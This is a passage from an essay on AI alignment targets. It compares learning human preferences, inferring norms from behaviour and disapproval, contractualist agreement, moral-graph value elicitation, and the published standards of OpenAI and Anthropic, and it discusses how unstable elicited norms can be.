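If she instead settles into choosing noisily by the Boltzmann rule, the service can also learn the sizes of the gaps, because she still sometimes chooses genres she likes less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a simple method based on how often she has chosen each option. In both cases, they assume that her true reward stays fixed while she learns about it, so their results don't cover a service that changes her tastes.

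### The last apple

Some behaviour that looks inconsistent follows a norm. In a well-known example from a 1993 article by Amartya Sen, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a bowl but takes one if the bowl holds two. Adding the second apple changes her choice between the first apple and nothing, although she has made no mistake.

If 90% of guests leave the last apple, the Boltzmann rule fixes the ratio of guests who take nothing to guests who take that apple at 9 to 1, whatever else is in the bowl. With a second, equally attractive apple, the predicted ratio is 9 to 1 to 1, so about 18% of guests should take an apple. If 90% of guests in fact take one when there are two, the prediction is wrong.

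| | Nothing | First apple | Second apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple: what guests do | 90% | 10% | – |
| Two apples: what the rule predicts | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Two apples: what guests do | 10% | 45% | 45% |

Fitting a single reward for apples to both situations doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of guests in each, the best fit predicts that 59% will leave the last apple and 41% will take nothing when there are two. Models in which guests' tastes differ can't explain the choices either. In such models, adding an option never makes an existing option more popular, but here the share who take the first apple rises from 10% to 45% when a second is added.

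A preferentist can reply that we have described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving one behind, so the two can have different rewards. If taking nothing has a reward of 0, taking the last apple −2.2, and taking an apple while leaving another 1.5, the Boltzmann rule fits both situations exactly. This is a good reply, but it depends on already knowing that it matters whether an apple is the last one.

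An observer who doesn't know the norm of leaving the last of the shared food for somebody else could describe the options in many other ways. The same choices would fit guests who avoid apples when the bowl holds an odd number, or who dislike apples with nothing next to them. With three apples in the bowl, the odd-number theory predicts that most guests will take nothing. Knowing the norm lets the observer pick the right description. It also helps to predict what guests will do with the last slice of cake, or after the host says "please finish these".

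Unlimited redescription also brings back utility functions that can fit any behaviour. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. One such function assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else.

A large neural network that saw enough dinners might find the right description without help, which would let it predict what guests do at similar dinners. But the description would not show whether a guest who leaves the last apple dislikes last apples or wants it and is being polite. A helper that thought she disliked it might throw the apple away, while one that understood that she was being polite might offer it to her once everyone else had finished.

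### Treating mistakes as the result of limited thinking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models of "resource rationality", which explain many apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. An algorithm based on this idea assigns a lower probability to an explanation of a person's behaviour if it would require the person to calculate a great deal or keep track of a complicated description of the world.

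Suppose a woman walks to a locked door, finds that she has no key and turns back. If a model treats people as good planners who make random errors, her behaviour might suggest that she never wanted what was behind the door. Under a model of limited planning, it would indicate that she wanted it but forgot about the key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite systems that infer goals from failed plans in this way, and suggest giving more weight to choices that people have thought about longer.

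They say that this approach "may avoid" the problem that simplicity can't solve. It gives a reason to reject the anti-rational Sam, who would have to work out which option was better and then avoid it. But that reason depends on the normative assumption that people are trying to achieve their goals within their limits. The approach also doesn't clearly settle whether Sam's beer is a considered choice or a habit he would rather drop.

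Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of the idea in which biases were the best use of limited thinking in the environments where people evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection applies less to models that start from people's own goals. But these models are still difficult to apply to a goal like being a good friend, which is much more complex than reaching a room.

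### Learning biases and goals together

An algorithm could try to learn people's biases instead of being given a list of them. It might first learn people's typical mistakes from tasks where researchers know the reward, then allow for those mistakes when it infers unknown rewards. It could also start by assuming that people are nearly rational and adjust that assumption to fit their behaviour. Different combinations of rewards and biases can explain the same behaviour, so each method needs an extra assumption to choose between them. The first assumes that people make the same mistakes in both kinds of task, and the second assumes that they are never far from rational.

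Rohin Shah and colleagues tested methods of this kind in 2019. Chan and colleagues report that the methods offered very little benefit over assuming the Boltzmann rule, and that Shah's team blamed the unreliable neural network that stood in for the human planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also report that the study found significant practical difficulties. A better network might remove some of these, but the methods would still need tasks with a known reward. Researchers can pay people to win a game, for example, but they can't be sure that money is the main reward, because a player may care more about impressing the experimenter.

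### Learning norms from compliance and disapproval

Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan proposed in 2024 that an AI agent should assume that the people around it share some norms, even if it doesn't yet know what they are. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, they describe agents that consider many possible rules and update the probability of each as they see others follow or break it. Each agent also has its own desires, so the method can explain an action by a desire, a norm or both.

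Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the dinner guests have a norm against taking the last apple. A guest leaves the apple 90% of the time if they have the norm and 50% of the time if they don't. Each guest who leaves the apple therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After five such guests, the probability of the norm is about 68%.

Then a sixth guest takes the apple and someone frowns. Suppose this guest would be as hungry with or without the norm, so that the frown is the only new evidence, and that a frown has a 50% chance if the norm exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The frown multiplies the odds by 10, and the probability rises to about 95%. One frown is worth almost as much as four polite guests. It also helps to exclude the possibility that the guests just don't like apples, since people rarely frown at someone for having a different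 taste in fruit. (The theory of appropriateness also gives disapproval a central role, but doesn't require people to work out explicit rules.)

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, newcomers quickly learned the norms of an existing group, including rules about using shared resources and rewarding those who worked for the group. Groups whose members began with different beliefs about the norms could also come to agree on them. These simulations show that the method can work when most agents comply and the true norm is among the rules the learner considers. But real norms have unwritten exceptions, and people often disapprove in private. An observer must also already know what frowns mean to treat one as evidence of disapproval, so the method still needs some assumptions that behaviour can't supply.

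## Whether norms and stated values make better targets

An AI system can learn which norms people already uphold from reactions such as frowns, but some of the roles AI now fills are new. No human adviser has talked to millions of strangers at once, so there is no settled practice to observe. Developers have to ask people which standards such a system should follow, or write the standards themselves. Critics of preferentism have proposed several ways to set these standards, and chatbot companies already publish their own.

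### The good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow the standards of its role. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant is a harder case, because over several years it might help the same woman with her tax return, her divorce and her vegetable garden. Her preferences will change in that time, and she won't be able to rank some options, so telling the assistant to satisfy her preferences won't always determine what it should do. It can still follow an instruction to help her as a good assistant would, because people can tell better from worse ways of helping someone who hasn't made up her mind. When a manager is torn between two candidates for a job, for instance, a good secretary arranges second interviews instead of choosing for him.

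The assistant still has to learn what the woman prefers, but it treats her preferences as information it needs to do its job. Its role also limits what it will do for her. If she is furious with her brother and asks for help with a cruel message, a good assistant might try to talk her out of it, and it might refuse to harm him directly. A system that served only her preferences would have no reason to do either, unless she also cared about him.

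The phrase "good assistant" doesn't by itself specify much about what an AI should do. The careers adviser and the job applicant's mother, for example, both think they are helping him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the phrase is vague, and think society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant does.

### Agreeing and adding up

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people whom an AI system affects to agree on its standards. They prefer this to adding up people's preferences, the approach that Harsanyi's theorem supports. They call their view contractualist, after the philosophical tradition that bases principles on what people could agree to.

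They use copyright to illustrate the problem. A company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Suppose 1,000 readers would each get £1 worth of enjoyment from the copies, while ten authors would each lose £50 in sales. If the authors can refuse, the readers have to offer them something, such as a licence fee of 60p per reader, which would give each author £60.

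| | Each reader | Each author | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Copying without payment | +£1 | −£50 | +£500 |
| Copying with a licence fee | +40p | +£10 | +£500 |

Adding up ranks copying above no copying, but it can't tell the last two rows apart because their totals are the same. Only the licence leaves everyone better off than no copying. The agreement also needs no exchange rate between one person's enjoyment and another's livelihood, since each person only compares the deal with having no deal. (The example puts everything in pounds because otherwise there would be no total to calculate.)

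Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that, in practice, no computer could work out the best outcome for everyone's preferences at once, and that any company or government that built a machine to try would have strong incentives to favour itself. They add that people don't have to rank every possible future to agree that assistants must not help with fraud. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, different groups don't need to agree at all, so the nun's convent and the poker player's club could each run its own assistant.

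Agreement is most likely to fail where a lot is at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties will at least settle on minimum safety standards in those cases. They also suggest that AI systems could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, because nobody can negotiate every case in advance. This takes much less effort than negotiating, but someone has to work out what people would have agreed to, and a company that does so may conclude that they would have agreed to the norms it prefers.

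### Norms without shared values

In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues extend their theory of appropriateness from human conduct to the governance of AI. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would agree on one set of values. They find this assumption in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. On that view, today's moral disagreements are mostly mistakes that better thinking would correct.

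Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Geometry still works without Euclid's assumption, but it describes a curved surface instead of a flat one. Similarly, they think researchers can build an approach to AI safety on the assumption that disagreement is permanent. The main question then becomes how people who disagree can live together. Their answer is conventions, laws and institutions. Drivers follow the same traffic laws whatever their religion, and someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because they accept the court's authority.

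The approach has four design principles:

- Contextual grounding: the system takes account of the setting it is in. In some cultures a blunt list of faults would strike the job applicant as honest help, while in others an adviser would hint at the faults so that he didn't lose face.
- Community customisation: communities can adapt the system to their own norms.
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps adjusting as norms change.
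- Polycentric governance: many overlapping bodies make the rules, instead of a single authority.

Leibo and colleagues cite research finding that disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This doesn't refute the axiom, since nobody has observed people under ideal conditions. But the practical argument doesn't depend on refuting it, because a chatbot has to answer people who disagree today, even if everyone would agree after a thousand years of discussion.

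Local norms can't settle disputes between communities. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. If an AI system handled the bakery's orders, the baker's community and the couple's would disagree about what it should do. Leibo and colleagues would leave such conflicts to courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They point out that these can work even when many people dislike the result, because people may obey a rule out of respect for the process, self-interest or habit. The state can also force people to comply, as the US government did when it enforced school desegregation.

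Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to justify an AI system's standards to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A rule that kept the peace but survived only through habit would not meet this requirement, though it could satisfy Leibo and colleagues.

### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a way to collect values from the public. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who went through these steps:

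1. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking which weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 had used.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what the participant thought a good answer should take into account. If the participant replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves, or about someone they admired. It turned the answers into a "values card", which lists what a person with this value pays attention to. It left out things that matter only as a means. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open, but what she values is whether it will let them talk intimately.
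3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three of these and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
4. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. Together the arrows form a "moral graph".

In this study, value B is wiser than value A in some context if a person who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there, because B clarifies what was important about A or balances it against something else. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose participants judge that helping the girl think through her options is wiser than just giving her facts, and that helping her find an experienced mentor is wiser still. The mentor value then gets credit from both judgments, although nobody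 compared it with giving her facts.

The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97% produced a values card. Afterwards, 89% said the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly relative to its neighbours. About 75% said they had gained respect for other participants.

Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at whether the method picks up expertise without anyone deciding who the experts are. In the 60 conversations where a participant said she had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgments came in, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

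The researchers compared their method with an earlier one in which people vote on one another's short statements about how AI should behave. That method produced principles such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which no developer could use. Values cards are much more specific. Three people who say they value honesty might get three different cards, one about admitting uncertainty, one about preventing misunderstandings and one about speaking from the heart.

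The agreement in the graph is weaker evidence than it seems because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A good test would give other participants the same pair of values with the story reversed. If most people approved of the change in both directions, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' values.

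Some of the agreement may also come from leaving out what people disagree about. The chatbot treats "Abortion is murder" as a slogan and looks for a personal value behind it, such as wanting to help the girl find people with more life experience. Participants who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to say their values expressed what they cared about. But someone who thinks abortion is murder also believes nobody should have one, and a card about finding mentors omits that belief. People on both sides could endorse the card and still disagree about whether a chatbot should give the girl the address of a clinic.

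### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies have written their own standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has revised it since the October 2025 version, and according to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the changes in December 2025 and August 2026 mostly concern teenagers, users' false premises and how models describe their own limits. Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026.

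| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Users' wishes | Follow instructions unless they conflict with OpenAI's rules or those of the developer who built the app | Serve the request along with the goals behind it, and respect decisions that are the user's to make |
| Users' wellbeing | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant | Give weight to long-term flourishing, without flattering or lecturing |
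| Norms | Some fixed rules, and many defaults that users can change | Act as a conscientious professional would in Claude's position, with a few absolute prohibitions |

OpenAI wants its models to largely follow users' wishes. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without asking for an ethical justification. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment and wants Claude to have good values of its own, although it wants Claude to put support for human oversight first.

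Both documents include interests as well as wishes. OpenAI promises to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A user's wish to keep talking doesn't establish that the time is beneficial, so someone has to judge that on other grounds. Norms have also become more prominent. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed respect for social norms under the aim of reflecting well on the company. By 2026, OpenAI was describing honesty and objectivity as "anchors for trust".

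Written standards still leave room for interpretation. Under OpenAI's rules, truthfulness is a default that a user can change only with an explicit instruction. When the job applicant asks the assistant to tell him his letter is great, he might be giving such an instruction, or he might want to know whether the letter is any good. Anthropic forbids Claude to tell even white lies, but it doesn't count a statement as a lie if both sides know it is a performance, so Claude would also have to decide which he meant.

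*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on the standards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using language models as judges. It found signs that the exact wording of some standards was at fault. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI says that newer models do better, but that none fully meets the standard yet.

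Training still uses preference data. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compared pairs of replies using written principles, and a reward model was trained on these comparisons and on people's comparisons of helpfulness. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest using the moral graph in a similar way, with annotators or a language model rating replies by how well they fit the wisest value for the context. With a written standard, raters choose the reply that better fits the standard instead of the one they prefer, but the training that follows can be almost the same.

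Users' preferences also influence decisions that the standards leave open. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time one of its models spends thinking because users preferred faster replies. If less thinking makes the answers worse, that choice favours what users want now over what is good for them.

### Eliciting norms

The main objection to all these proposals is that developers have to ask people about norms and values too, and the answers may be as unstable as any others. In PluriHarms, for example, annotators judged harm rather than saying what they liked, yet some rated the two versions of the reactor request very differently.

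Defenders of norms might hope that discussion, reasons or a clearer description of the role would make people's answers more stable. Discussion can help, depending on who takes part. In an experiment by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003), people read an article about campaign finance that emphasised either free speech or the influence of special interests. The emphasis affected their opinions, even after they talked with others who had read the same version, but the effect disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both versions. Participants in the moral graph study talked to a chatbot and not to one another, so they didn't get this protection.

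The evidence on thinking harder and giving reasons is more mixed. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003) found that people who enjoy careful thought were as susceptible to framing as anyone else when they saw only one wording. They were more consistent than others when they saw both, probably because they noticed that the two problems were the same. Giving reasons can make choices worse. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first had to explain their likes and dislikes tended to choose different posters from the other students and were less satisfied weeks later. People may give too much weight to the reasons that are easiest to put into words.

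A detailed standard seems to help more. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2022) asked three groups to label social media posts as hateful or not. Agreement was about 0.78 among people given long guidelines, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.2 among people given no guidelines, and adding only a short definition didn't raise it. This is good evidence for writing detailed role descriptions rather than instructions as brief as "be helpful". But people can agree because they are applying the same rule, even if they would have written a different rule themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people would give stable answers about what the guidelines should contain.

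OpenAI says its staff often reach consensus on the Model Spec once they write down the trade-offs precisely. That fits the results on guidelines and discussion, though staff at one company have a lot in common and work to a deadline, which may make agreement easier. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report interviewing anyone twice, so their study can't show whether a person would produce the same values card a month later. Researchers could test this by repeating some interviews with a differently worded opening question.

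Researchers who elicit norms can't treat every effect of wording as an error, because some may be part of the norm itself. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) asked people to rate how appropriate it was to divide $10 between two players in various ways, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. This gave them a reason to report the shared norm and not their own taste. In one version, the first player starts with all the money and can give some away. In another, each player starts with $5 and the first can give money or take it. People thought it less appropriate for the first player to end up with all $10 by taking the other's $5 than by giving nothing. Most people see these as different acts, though an economist who looks only at the final amounts would call the difference a framing effect.

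One clear advantage of written norms over labels is that publishing them makes some mistakes easier to find and correct. Anyone can read a badly worded sentence in a published standard and complain about it, but an odd question put to annotators can influence thousands of comparisons without anyone outside the company finding out. OpenAI says it has changed the Model Spec many times in response to public feedback. Publishing norms doesn't make people's views more stable, however.

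### Unjust norms

An AI system that learns existing norms may also learn unjust ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many norms are oppressive, and they propose aiming for norms that people would accept under fair conditions, which may differ from a society's current norms. They also object to majority votes on harm. If most annotators don't recognise an antisemitic trope, the majority will approve it. Developers could instead choose annotators from the groups most at risk, who often know more about the harm. In serious disagreements, they could also give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly, but this is risky because a single believer could then stop a chatbot from discussing any criticism of his religion.

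Local customisation makes the problem harder. Suppose the leaders of a community want its assistant to discourage girls from applying to university. Leibo and colleagues can reply that every community belongs to a wider society whose courts and laws limit what it may do, and that some norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, are very widely shared. But a sixteen-year-old girl may have little influence on either her community's norms or the country's laws. Anyone who objects on her behalf will probably appeal to her interests.

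### Who takes part

Someone also has to decide who negotiates and what rights they start with. In the copyright example, the authors got £60 each because they could refuse. If the law already allowed free copying, the readers would have no reason to pay them. The negotiation can't decide who holds the copyright, because its result depends on who already holds it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the starting position has to be fair, but they leave open what makes it fair.

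Current practice is far from a negotiation among everyone affected. Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens have written parts of it, but a group from departments such as research, product and legal makes the final decision. The moral graph came from 500 residents of one country. Neither process gives much say to people who don't use the system but are affected by it, such as the brother who receives the cruel message.

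Contractualists can answer that preferentists have the same problem, since someone must also decide whose preferences to count and how much weight to give each. They can add that a first agreement doesn't have to be perfect if more people can later help revise it. No election had given the first voters in any democracy the authority to decide who could vote, but many democracies later extended the vote to people they had excluded. This depends on people who already have power being willing to share it, and an AI company may have less reason to do that than a government that faces protests.

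### Are agreements just preferences about rules?

A preferentist can argue that agreement adds nothing beyond preferences. The authors and the readers both accept the licence because they prefer it to having no deal. If people agree on a rule for chatbots, they presumably prefer living with that rule to having none. An AI system could then learn people's preferences about rules and choose the rules that best satisfy those preferences.

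This is largely right about agreements that are only bargains. Such a deal depends on what each side wants and what it would get without an agreement, so preferences and starting rights explain nearly all of it. It is less convincing for the more demanding kind of agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, in which each person must be able to justify the rule to the others. Suppose 90% of a town would rather its chatbot never mentioned the local mosque, just because they dislike it. If they feel strongly enough, adding up everyone's preferences about rules will support the ban. Under the more demanding kind of agreement, the mosque's members can reasonably reject the ban, and the majority can't justify it to them by saying how much they dislike the mosque.

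A preferentist could avoid this result by leaving hostile preferences out of the sum. Harsanyi himself wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy or resentment. But to exclude them, he had to judge people's reasons for wanting something as well as how much they wanted it.
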